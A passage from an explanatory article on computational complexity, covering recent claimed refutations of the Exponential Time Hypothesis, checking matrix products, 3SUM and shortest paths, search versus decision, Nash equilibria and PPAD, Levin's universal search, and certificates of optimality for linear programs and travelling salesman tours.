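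OpenAI's algorithm also copies variables, so that each occurs in at most three constraints, and replaces the constraints with polynomials that give the right values on 0s and 1s. According to *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026), the algorithm then evaluates these polynomials at other, carefully chosen numbers. It recovers the exact count from the results by interpolation, which reconstructs a function from a sample of its values. It needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

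### When the new algorithms become faster

A factor of √log n in the exponent is a very small saving. An algorithm that takes 2^(c·n/√log n) steps is faster than exhaustive search only when log n exceeds c². If c is 100, n has to exceed 2^10,000, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

Majdoddin used the leading term of the proved running time of Anthropic's algorithm to estimate when it overtakes the best earlier ones. For general 3-SAT, this happens at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Several improvements to the algorithm lower the estimate to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). For counting the solutions of formulas with equal numbers of variables and clauses, the improvements lower the crossover from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420. Majdoddin also proved, again in terms of the leading term, that a broad class of algorithms containing Anthropic's recursion cannot gain anything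 for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. No known algorithm comes close to that limit.

OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the version in its main text tries all assignments on any formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A version in an appendix does the same on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The seven-minute figure in the table therefore still applies to every formula that fits in a computer.

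### The hypotheses that survive

The new algorithms are still consistent with an older and weaker conjecture. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which states that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm can decide in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time whether a formula of length L, with clauses of any length, is satisfiable. After October 2026 several researchers proposed a similar statement about 3-SAT, often called weak ETH, which rules out O(2^(n^(1−ε))) time for every ε > 0, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithms violate neither hypothesis, because dividing n by √log n saves less than dividing it by any fixed positive power of n. For example, n^0.99 is smaller than n/√log n once n passes about 2^440.

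Brunner and colleagues proved that weak ETH and SH are equivalent. A formula of length L translates into a 3-SAT formula with on the order of L variables, so an algorithm that violated weak ETH would also violate SH. The other direction is harder because a 3-SAT formula with n variables can have on the order of n³ clauses, so an algorithm that is fast in terms of length might be slow in terms of n. Sparsification solves this problem by splitting the formula into at most 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) formulas, each with not much more than n clauses. If δ is small enough, an algorithm that violated SH could solve all of them fast enough to violate weak ETH.

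Most lower bounds based on ETH still hold under SH, with slightly weaker exponents. One example is the problem of finding a tour through every dot of a network drawn without crossing lines. A known reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into a network with on the order of s² dots. An algorithm that took 2^(N^0.49) steps on N dots would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which SH rules out. ETH rules out slightly more, namely every exponent that grows more slowly than √N.

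SH does not preserve the finer distinctions between running times that followed from ETH. Suppose a network's dots form a k × k grid, and the task is to choose one dot from each row so that all k are joined to each other. There are k^k = 2^(k·log k) choices, and ETH implied that no algorithm could improve on that exponent by more than a constant factor. SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes 2^k steps. According to Molter, Szeider has proposed assuming the ETH bound as a separate hypothesis.

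One ETH-based lower bound turned out to be false. The cluster editing problem asks whether adding or deleting at most k lines can turn a network into separate groups whose members are all joined to each other. Cao and Chen had conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k, and later papers showed that no such algorithm exists if ETH is true. Firbas and Sorge have now used the new 3-SAT algorithms to prove that one does exist.

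SH is also unproved and could fail as ETH did. There is some evidence that the new techniques will not refute it. Majdoddin proved that the exponent cannot improve by a fixed power of n for one family of algorithms that merge clusters as Anthropic's does.

### Checking a matrix product

Finding can also be slower than checking when both take polynomial time, and the gap can matter a lot in practice. The schoolbook way to multiply two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes n³ multiplications. In the late 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a claimed product with about 3n² multiplications.

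Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a prover claims that it is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier picks a column r of random 0s and 1s, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with Cr. If AB = C, the two always agree. Here are the four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
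|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

The check misses this error half the time, and it misses no other error more often. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row and some column j. If every entry of r except the jth is fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes that row's entry in (AB − C)r by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. At least half of all choices of r therefore expose the error. Twenty independent rounds reduce the chance of missing it to less than one in a million, provided the prover commits to C before the verifier picks r. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take 6 billion multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes a trillion.

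Faster matrix multiplication narrows the gap. In October 2026 the best known exponent was a little below 2.372. The proof that OpenAI released in late November showed that the true exponent is 9/4 for methods that use only arithmetic operations. For these methods, there is therefore a proven gap between n^(9/4) for multiplying and n² for checking.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Checking a proposed triple takes two additions. The textbook algorithm sorts the list and then, for each number, sweeps inward from both ends to look for a pair that cancels it. This takes about n² steps.

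All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, where each link has a length. The textbook method checks, for each point in turn, whether going through it shortens the route between any other pair, which takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had improved this method only by factors smaller than any fixed power of n. Many theorists assumed that no algorithm could be substantially faster, and used this assumption to explain why progress on dozens of other problems seemed to have stalled.

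In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both assumptions by giving algorithms that solve 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) time and APSP in O(n^2.9995) time when the inputs are whole numbers of moderate size. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm. Earlier researchers had reduced both problems to finding triangles in a sparse network to show that finding triangles was hard. Because of those reductions, a faster way to find triangles also gives faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

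The triangle problem amounts to multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one when only a small share of the product's entries matter. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method computes every entry, while the new algorithm skips operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Ignoring constant factors, this cuts the running time by only about 1% for 3SUM with a million numbers, and n would have to reach 2^1250 to cut it in half. Researchers quickly built on the result, and *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026) cites a simpler 3SUM algorithm that doesn't use matrix multiplication.

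A "no" answer to 3SUM is harder to certify than a "yes", since the verifier has to be sure that none of the roughly n³/6 triples adds up to zero. In *Nondeterministic Extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2016), Carmosino and colleagues gave a certificate that takes only about n^1.5 steps to check. The certificate is a prime p and a list of every triple whose sum is divisible by p. For the numbers −9, 1, 2 and 4, the prover could choose p = 7 and list the single triple 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The verifier uses the fast Fourier transform to count the triples whose sums are divisible by p, confirms that the list contains that many different triples, and checks that none of them adds up to zero. Any triple with a sum of zero would be on the list, because zero is divisible by every prime. The list can be short because a nonzero sum has few prime factors, so some prime of around n^1.5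 divides only about n^1.5 of the sums.

For all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), a list of routes proves that the claimed distances are achievable, but ruling out shorter routes by testing every detour takes n³ steps, as many as the textbook solution. Carmosino and colleagues reduced the checking time to about n^((3+ω)/2), where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. This was about n^2.69 with the best bound on ω known in 2016, and would be about n^2.63 if ω = 9/4.

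### Known algorithms and proved lower bounds

Most of these gaps are between a particular algorithm for finding and a particular algorithm for checking. As the last column shows, they do not prove that finding must be harder than checking.

| Problem | Finding, fastest method above | Checking | Proved minimum for finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 2^(O(n·log log n / √log n)) | 3m lookups | not even n² steps |
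| Matrix product | about n^(9/4) | about 3n² per random round | about n^(9/4) arithmetic operations |
| 3SUM | n^1.9992 | two additions for "yes", about n^1.5 for "no" | n, to read the list |
| APSP | n^2.9995 | about n^2.63 | n², to write the answer |

Stronger lower bounds than these exist for restricted kinds of algorithm, but other kinds can beat them. Theorists had proved that any algorithm that examines the numbers only by testing weighted sums of three at a time needs on the order of n² steps to solve 3SUM. The algorithm of Alman and Vassilevska Williams is faster because it hashes whole numbers to smaller values before looking for triangles. Like VP ≠ VNP, the n^(9/4) bound on matrix multiplication covers only arithmetic operations, so it might not apply to ordinary programs.

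## From knowing that a solution exists to finding it

The two algorithms that refuted ETH in October 2026 count the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula but do not produce one. This hardly matters for 3-SAT, because anyone who can get correct yes-or-no answers about whether formulas are satisfiable can use them to build an assignment with little extra work. The same holds for every NP-complete problem. For other problems in NP, the link between deciding and finding is weaker, and for some the yes-or-no answer does not help at all.

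### One variable at a time

Suppose a solver answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a formula has a solution, and we use it on the same seven clauses over a, b, c and d. We first call it on the whole formula, then fix one more variable for each later call. Fixing a variable simplifies the formula, because we can drop the clauses that now hold and delete the literals that are now false from the rest.

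| Call | Values fixed | Clauses left | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | all seven | yes |
| 2 | a true | b ∨ d, b ∨ ¬d, ¬b ∨ c ∨ d, ¬b ∨ c ∨ ¬d, ¬b ∨ ¬c | no |
| 3 | a false, b true | c ∨ d, c ∨ ¬d, ¬c ∨ d | yes |
| 4 | a false, b and c true | d | yes |
| 5 | a false, b, c and d true | none | yes |

The first call showed that a solution exists, so the "no" from the second call means that a must be false. The fifth call confirms the complete assignment. A formula with n variables needs n + 1 calls. Theorists call a problem self-reducible when, as here, a solver for smaller instances is enough to solve a larger one.

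A "yes" can be useful even if the solver is unreliable. If a wrong answer leads to a bad assignment, checking that assignment against the original clauses will reveal the error. A wrong "no" on the first call is worse because it leaves no assignment to check.

An extra factor of n doesn't turn polynomial time into exponential time, but it matters on a finer scale, since n + 1 calls on formulas of length n or more take at least n² steps. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar showed that no method is likely to bring the total down to quasi-linear time, meaning n times a power of log n. Such a method would give every problem in NP an algorithm that takes 2^((log n)^k) steps for some constant k, which would refute even the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

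The calls must also happen in sequence, because each question depends on the previous answer. This is a drawback on parallel machines, which use many processors to try to finish in time polynomial in log n. Bipartite matching, the problem of giving each of n workers a different job they can do, has been studied in this setting since the 1980s. The early parallel methods needed random bits. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf removed the randomness in June 2026, both for deciding whether a full matching exists and for finding one.

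### Clique, factoring and the choice of question

The method extends to any NP-complete problem L, even if its instances have no variables to fix. Given an instance x and a yes-or-no solver for L, the steps are:

1. Write the Cook–Levin formula, which is satisfiable exactly when the verifier for L accepts x with some certificate.
2. Fix that formula's variables one at a time. To answer each question, translate the simplified formula into an instance of L and ask the solver. Such a translation exists because L is NP-complete.
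3. Read the certificate off the top row of the table that the finished assignment describes.

Bellare and Goldwasser note in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1992) that an efficient method for deciding whether an NP-complete problem has a solution also gives an efficient way to find one, whatever kind of certificate the problem's verifier accepts.

There is often a more direct method. In the 21-dot network built from the seven clauses, the task is to find seven dots that are all joined to each other. If the first call returns "yes", the algorithm goes through the dots one by one, removing each and making another call to check whether the remaining network still contains such a group. If it does, the dot stays out, and otherwise the algorithm puts it back. After 22 calls, one at the start and one for each dot, only the seven dots of one group remain.

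To factor 221 using yes-or-no questions, we can ask whether it has a factor greater than 1 and below k, for different values of k. Asking only whether it has any factor other than 1 and itself would test whether it is prime, but a "yes" would not reveal the factor. The smallest factor is at most 14, because 15² is 225. The answer is "no" for k = 8, 11 and 13 and "yes" for k = 14, so the smallest factor is 13 and the other is 17. Each question roughly halves the remaining range. A composite 400-digit number has a factor below 10²⁰⁰, so about 665 questions are enough to find one, whereas trial division could need around 10²⁰⁰ steps. Dividing by the factor and repeating the process gives the complete factorisation.

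### When a decision solver may not be enough

Composite numbers also show that one decision problem can have several kinds of certificate. A factor is one kind. But since primality can be tested in polynomial time, a verifier could also ignore the certificate and run the test, which makes finding a certificate trivial. So whether search reduces to decision can depend on which kind of certificate we want.

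Leslie Valiant seems to have been the first to give evidence that being able to decide whether a solution exists does not always make it easy to find one. Valiant assumed that P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, meaning that some problem has short certificates for both its "yes" and its "no" answers but no polynomial-time algorithm. If a certificate of either kind counts as a solution, every instance has a solution, so a decision solver always outputs "yes" and does not help find one. Finding a solution is still hard, because it would reveal which answer to the original problem is correct. Deciding whether N has a factor below k may be such a problem, because N's prime factors certify either answer.

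In this example the decision problem is trivial, so a solver for it does not help. Borodin and Demers (1976) proved a stronger result under the same assumption. They constructed a kind of certificate for which the decision problem is outside P, but even with a solver for it, certificates cannot be found in polynomial time.

This is consistent with the self-reducibility of 3-SAT, because fixing one variable at a time finds a solution only if the solver is correct about every formula along the way. The Cook–Levin theorem turns Valiant's instances into formulas that are all satisfiable, so a solver that handles only those formulas can always output "yes". Once we fix a variable, the simplified formula may fall outside this family, and the solver's answer may be wrong.

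Bellare and Goldwasser looked for a stronger example, a problem for which search does not reduce to decision whatever certificates are used. They proved, in work whose journal version appeared in 1994, that NP contains such a problem if EE ≠ NEE. EE is the class of problems solvable in 2^(c·2ⁿ) steps for some constant c. NEE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a verifier can check within such a time limit. The assumption is a version of P ≠ NP for double-exponential time.

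The proof starts with a problem in NEE but not in EE and pads each k-bit instance with zeros until it is n = 2^(2^k) bits long. A running time of 2^(c·2^k) is only n^c in terms of the new length, so the padded problem is in NP but not in P. Very few strings can be "yes" instances of the padded problem. They must have 2, 4, 16, 256 or 65,536 bits, and so on, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 candidates with at most 65,536 bits.

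Suppose some program could find certificates for this problem using a solver's yes-or-no answers. We could run the program without the solver by answering "no" to every query about a string that is not a candidate, and splitting the run in two to try both answers when the query is about a candidate. For an instance of n = 65,536 bits, with queries no longer than the instance, this gives at most 2³¹ runs, which is n²/2. In general, the number of runs is polynomial in n. One run has all the right answers, so it finds a certificate if one exists, and the verifier rejects any false certificates from the other runs. This would solve the problem in polynomial time, but the problem is not in P, so no such program exists.

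The assumption EE ≠ NEE implies P ≠ NP, but Bellare and Goldwasser left open whether P ≠ NP alone is enough. Impagliazzo and Sudan independently reached the same result as Bellare and Goldwasser from a different assumption about single-exponential time, NE ≠ coNE.

These constructions are artificial. Bellare and Goldwasser also discuss a natural problem, which is to decide whether a number x is the remainder when some square is divided by N. Deciding this may be easier than proving the answer. With N = 221 and x = 4, both 2 and 15 are square roots of x, since 15² = 225 = 221 + 4. Anyone who can find such roots can also factor N. For example, someone can secretly pick 2, square it, and ask for a root of 4. If the reply is 15, then 15 − 2 = 13 is a factor of 221. The reply doesn't depend on which root was picked, so a random choice succeeds at least half the time when N has two different odd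 prime factors. No comparable method is known for factoring N using only yes-or-no answers about whether roots exist.

### Problems that always have a solution

Valiant's construction belongs to TFNP ("total function NP"), the class of search problems in which every instance has at least one solution and solutions are quick to check. Factoring is in TFNP because every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation. The decision version of a TFNP problem asks whether a solution exists, and the answer is always yes, so all the difficulty is in finding one.

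A TFNP problem is unlikely to be NP-complete, even if it is very hard. If 3-SAT reduced to one, each formula would translate into an instance of that problem, and each solution of the instance would translate back into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict that none exists. Every TFNP instance has a solution, so even an unsatisfiable formula's instance would have one, and that solution would be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable. NP would then equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026), in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, credit this result to a 1991 paper by Megiddo and Papadimitriou.

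### Nash equilibria

The best-known example of a total problem that appears hard is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses among actions with certain probabilities, and no player can do better on average by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has one.

In a football penalty kick, the shooter aims left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right. Suppose a shot always goes in if the keeper dives the wrong way, never goes in if both choose left, and goes in half the time if both choose right. One proposed equilibrium is that each player chooses left with probability 1/3. We can check it by computing the chance of a goal for each player's actions when the other player uses these probabilities. A shot to the left scores with probability 2/3, and so does a shot to the right, at 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2. The keeper also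 concedes with probability 2/3 whichever way he dives, so neither player can gain by changing.

Linear programming efficiently finds equilibria of two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for games in general. If we knew which actions each player in a two-player game uses with positive probability, linear programming could find the probabilities. But if each player has 50 actions, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of those sets of actions to try.

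Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that the problem is complete for a class called PPAD. Their proof covered games with three or more players, and Chen, Deng and Teng soon extended it to two. (With three or more players the exact probabilities may be irrational, so the task is to find an approximate equilibrium.)

PPAD contains every problem that reduces to one called End of the Line. This problem concerns a network of dots labelled with n-bit strings, each with at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. A small program computes the neighbours of any dot. Given a dot with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another dot with exactly one arrow. One must exist, because the path from the given dot never returns to a dot it has visited and the network is finite. For n = 3, the path might run from 000 to 101, then 011,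 then 110. Checking that 110 is an end takes a couple of runs of the program. Finding it by following the arrows takes three steps here, but could take nearly 2¹⁰⁰ when n = 100.

Nash's existence proof contains such a path. It relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous map of a square into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* describes a search for a point that barely moves. The search divides the square into tiny triangles and colours each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which the map moves it. If a triangle has all three colours, the map pushes three neighbouring points in conflicting directions, which a continuous map can do only if it hardly moves them. The search enters a triangle through a side with one red and one yellow end. If the third corner is blue, the search is over.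 Otherwise the triangle has exactly one other red-yellow side, which leads into the next triangle. With suitable colours along the edge of the square, this walk can neither repeat itself nor leave the square, so it must end at a triangle with all three colours. The other half of the completeness proof encodes any End of the Line instance as a game whose equilibria reveal an end.

The difficulty changes if we ask for a particular equilibrium rather than any equilibrium. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-complete. Finding the one at the end of a specified path is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) covers a case in between, where each equilibrium has a sign and only positive ones count. This corresponds to accepting dots where a path stops but not dots where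 another path starts.

### How hard PPAD is

If P = NP, every problem in PPAD is easy. But P ≠ NP would not show that any of them is hard, so the case for their hardness is somewhat weaker than for 3-SAT. For a long time, it rested on failed attempts to find fast algorithms and on strong cryptographic assumptions.

Fleming and colleagues have proved a version that needs no such assumption, in a setting where everyone can query the same randomly chosen function. They show how to use that function to efficiently generate End of the Line instances that any solver making polynomially many queries has only a negligible chance of solving. This is good evidence that the hidden path has no general shortcut, but it does not show that real games are hard, because a real game comes with a full description that an algorithm can inspect. It is also unknown whether the existence of one-way functions, which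 are easy to compute and hard to invert, would make any problem in PPAD hard.

Other classes within TFNP are based on other reasons a solution must exist. PPP uses the pigeonhole principle: if n letters go into n − 1 boxes, two letters must share a box. PLS uses the fact that a process that keeps improving must eventually stop. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* connects PLS to the method of fixing one variable at a time by showing that a total problem lies in PLS if a solver for its smaller instances is enough to solve larger ones.

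### Levin's universal search

In a second theorem in his 1973 paper, Levin stated that every search problem with a fast verifier has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor, plus a term polynomial in the length of the instance. He later recalled finding this result while excited by Kolmogorov's work on measuring information, which also relied on a universal machine.

The algorithm is the master program described earlier, which runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs. In a simple version, the programs take steps in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, and so on, so program k gets one step in every 2^k. If program 10 needs a million steps to find a solution and have it checked, the whole search takes about a billion steps.

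The slowdown is the same for every instance, so, as *the best algorithm ever* (2023) explains, the method factors numbers in polynomial time if any program does. By the same reasoning, Levin's method has been able since 1973 to solve satisfiable 3-SAT formulas within a constant factor of the time that the algorithms of October 2026 need to find an assignment. But nothing in the theorem indicated that this time was shorter than anyone expected. The method also always stops on total problems such as Nash equilibrium.

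The constant makes the method useless in practice, even with a better schedule. If each program of ℓ bits gets about 2^(−ℓ) of the steps, its slowdown falls from as much as 2^(2^ℓ) to about 2^ℓ. But at a billion steps a second, a 100-bit program, which is only a dozen characters of text, would still get one step every 40 trillion years.

A verifier makes it safe to run untrusted programs, but search can still be slow because the verifier doesn't help choose which program to run. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether universal search's slowdown could be polynomial in the program's length instead of exponential. A polynomial slowdown is unlikely because it would imply that P equals NP. For every satisfiable formula with n variables, some program of little more than n bits prints a solution. If the slowdown were polynomial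 in that length, universal search would reach this program and find the solution in polynomial time.

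## Checking that a solution is the best one

Levin's universal search stops as soon as a verifier accepts some program's output. This works for problems like 3-SAT, where a verifier can judge each assignment on its own. But the task is often to find the best solution, and recognising it requires knowing that no other solution is better.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the cheapest tour (a round trip that visits each city once) given the cost of travel between every two of n cities. Adding up n costs is enough to check that a tour costs at most k. But the claim that no tour is cheaper concerns every possible tour, and 20 cities have about 60 million billion of them.

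### Claims that nothing better exists

The question of whether some tour has length at most k is in NP, because such a tour is a short certificate for a "yes". The opposite question, whether every tour is longer than k, is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Here, a tour of length at most k certifies a "no". The obvious evidence for a "yes" is a list of all the tours with their lengths, which is far too long to read.

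A cleverer certificate might exist, since nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because swapping "yes" and "no" turns any problem in P into another problem in P. Most researchers expect that NP and coNP differ. If they are right, no NP-complete problem has short certificates for all its "no" answers, because reductions would then give every problem in NP such certificates.

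Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz proved in 1977 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given tour is longer than necessary, so having a good tour does not help in general. Their proof uses Hamiltonian circuits, which are round trips along the lines of a network that visit every dot once. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete even when we are given a path that visits all n dots once without returning to the start. The proof treats the dots as cities, with a distance of 1 between joined dots and 2 between the others. Following the path and then jumping back to the start gives a tour of length n + 1, unless the two ends are joined, in which case the tour is already a Hamiltonian circuit. A shorter tour would have to have length n and use only lines of the network. So anyone who could tell whether the first tour is optimal could also tell whether the network has a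 Hamiltonian circuit.

A slightly different question is whether the shortest tour has length exactly k. The answer is "yes" if some tour has length at most k, which is an NP claim, and no tour is shorter than k, which is a coNP claim. In the early 1980s Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class DP, which contains the problems whose "yes" instances are those that satisfy both an NP condition and a coNP condition. They proved that the exact-length question is DP-complete, so it is as hard as deciding, given two formulas, whether the first has a solution and the second has none. If P = NP, all of these questions can be answered in polynomial time. Otherwise, short certificates of optimality for every instance would require NP to equal coNP.

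### Linear programming duality

For some optimisation problems, every optimal solution does have a short certificate. The most important of them is linear programming, in which the goal and all the limits are sums of multiples of the variables. Suppose a bakery earns 4 on each tray of bread and 5 on each tray of cakes. Bread takes 2 kilos of flour and an hour of oven time per tray, and cakes take 1 kilo and two hours. The bakery has 13 kilos of flour and 14 oven hours. With x trays of bread and y of cakes, neither of them negative, it wants to maximise 4x + 5y subject to:

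- 2x + y ≤ 13 (flour)
- x + 2y ≤ 14 (oven)

Someone proposes x = 4 and y = 5, which earns 41. Adding the flour limit to twice the oven limit gives 4x + 5y ≤ 13 + 28 = 41, so no plan can earn more. The multipliers 1 and 2 are therefore a complete certificate that this plan is optimal.

Other multipliers give weaker bounds. For example, doubling both limits gives 6x + 6y ≤ 54, so the profit cannot exceed 54. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. By the duality theorem, which dates from the late 1940s, if a linear program has an optimal solution, the dual's best bound equals that solution's value. The multipliers never need many more digits than the instance itself, so the certificate is always short.

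The max-flow min-cut theorem is a special case. Suppose pipes can carry 5 litres a second from a source S to a junction A, 2 from S to a junction B, 1 from A to B, 2 from A to a drain T, and 6 from B to T. Sending 3 litres a second to A and 2 to B delivers 5 to T. No flow can deliver more, because all the water has to pass through the pipe from S to B, the pipe from A to B or the pipe from A to T, and together these can carry only 5. In every such network, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes that separates S from T.

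Checking the bakery's multipliers takes about one multiplication for each number in the instance, however many digits those numbers have. Until recently, no algorithm for finding the solution had a comparable guarantee. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programming is in P. But his method may need more arithmetic operations when the numbers are longer, as Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* explains. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on how many variables and limits there are. Whether such an algorithm existed was still an open problem when Natura published *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* in February 2026. OpenAI released one on 24 November, according to Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

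On the same day, OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerned the simplex method, a classic way to solve linear programs. The bakery's possible plans form a four-sided region, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until no step increases the profit. With more variables, the region becomes a many-dimensional solid. OpenAI constructed solids in which no path of polynomially many edges connects certain corners. A simplex method that visits only corners of the original solid therefore cannot always finish in polynomial time, although the multipliers that certify its final answer stay short. Huiberts sees little practical effect. The smallest of these solids has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and practical versions of the method shift the limits slightly as they run. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that such shifts can make the method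 run in polynomial time.

### Certificates that a number is prime

The claim that a number is prime is also a claim that something does not exist, namely a factor other than 1 and itself. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime n has a short certificate, consisting of a number g and the prime factors of n − 1. The verifier checks that g^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and that g^((n−1)/q) does not for any prime q that divides n − 1.

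For n = 13, the certificate could be g = 2 together with the factorisation 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. When divided by 13, 2¹² leaves remainder 1, 2⁶ leaves 12 and 2⁴ leaves 3. The remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat in a cycle, and the first check shows that the cycle's length divides 12. A shorter cycle would have a length that divides 6 or 4, which the other two checks rule out. So the cycle has twelve different remainders (2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10, 7 and 1), which are all the numbers from 1 to 12. Each of these numbers has a power that leaves remainder 1, so none of them shares a factor with 13, and 13 is therefore prime.

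The verifier must also check that the listed factors are prime, so each factor has its own certificate, and so on down to 2. The factors shrink fast enough that the total number of primes listed grows only in proportion to the number of digits in n.

Primality and linear programming thus had short certificates for both answers, which put them in NP ∩ coNP, before anyone knew polynomial-time algorithms for them. They were two of the three problems that Karp could not classify in 1972. A similar case is a type of two-player game that combines chance with full information about the position. In 1992 Anne Condon showed that deciding which player has the advantage is in NP ∩ coNP, and Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies among the results of November 2026. These cases give some reason to suspect that problems with certificates for both answers are easy. The main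 counterexample is factoring, for which nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm that runs on ordinary computers.

### Finding a tour and certifying it

Linear programming also helps certify solutions to NP-complete problems, although the certificates can become very long. For the travelling salesman problem, the method goes back to George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson, who solved an instance with 49 cities (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 1998). It assigns each link between two cities a fraction from 0 to 1. The fractions at each city must add up to 2, and those on the links leaving any group of cities must add up to at least 2, unless the group contains every city. Every tour obeys these rules, with 1 for each link it uses and 0 for the rest, so the dual multipliers prove a lower bound on the length of every tour. The bound may not be tight, because some fractional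 solutions also obey the rules and may have a shorter total length than any tour.

There are two ways to raise the bound. One is to add more rules that every tour obeys but the current fractional solution breaks. The other is to pick a link and split the problem into two branches, one for tours that use the link and one for tours that do not. The branches can split again, forming a tree. The proof is complete when the bound at the end of every branch rules out a better tour.

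One well-known travelling salesman instance came from a chip design problem at Bell Laboratories and has 85,900 cities. In 1991 the best known tour was within 0.1% of the shortest possible one, according to University of Waterloo records. Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist, later found the first tour of optimal length, 142,382,641 units. Proving it optimal took about 136 CPU years (one CPU year is one processor running for a year), spread over clusters of machines from February 2005 to April 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) built a certificate from the tour, the search tree and a linear program for the end of each branch. A checker can confirm the bounds one by one without repeating the search for good rules and places to split.

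The gap between finding and certifying was even clearer for a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Helsgaun received the data on 10 December 2024 and within an hour had a tour that later turned out to be 0.09% too long. By the next day he had one that takes 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days. Three independent runs of his program had produced tours of this length by 14 December, which suggested that it was optimal but did not prove it. The proof took until March 2025. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares it with four earlier tours based on road maps:

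| Stops | Year solved | Subproblems in the tree | Total CPU years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 |

The researchers spent longer on each subproblem in the Korean tour to keep the search tree small, but they note that they may just have been lucky with this instance. Helsgaun's tour also made the proof easier, because they could discard any branch whose bound was at least the tour's length. There are roughly 2 × 10^367,308 possible tours of the bars, so these proofs can't work by listing them all.

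Some tours have still not been proved optimal. For 71,009 cities in China, the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a tour of length 4,566,506 and a proved lower bound of 4,565,452. The tour may well be optimal, but the bound shows only that it is within about 0.02% of optimal.

### Proofs that a formula has no solution

A branching search can also prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. The proof can be a list of deductions, each combining two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation. Take the formula with variables a, b, c and d, including the eighth clause, a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d, that removed its last two solutions. Clauses 2 and 3 combine to give ¬a ∨ b, since the value of d can satisfy only one of them. Clauses 4 and 5 give ¬b ∨ c in the same way, and clauses 7 and 8 give a ∨ ¬c. Clause 1 and ¬b ∨ c give a ∨ c, which together with a ∨ ¬c forces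 a to be true. Then b and c must also be true, but clause 6 rules out all three being true. The full proof has ten steps, and a verifier can check each one quickly.

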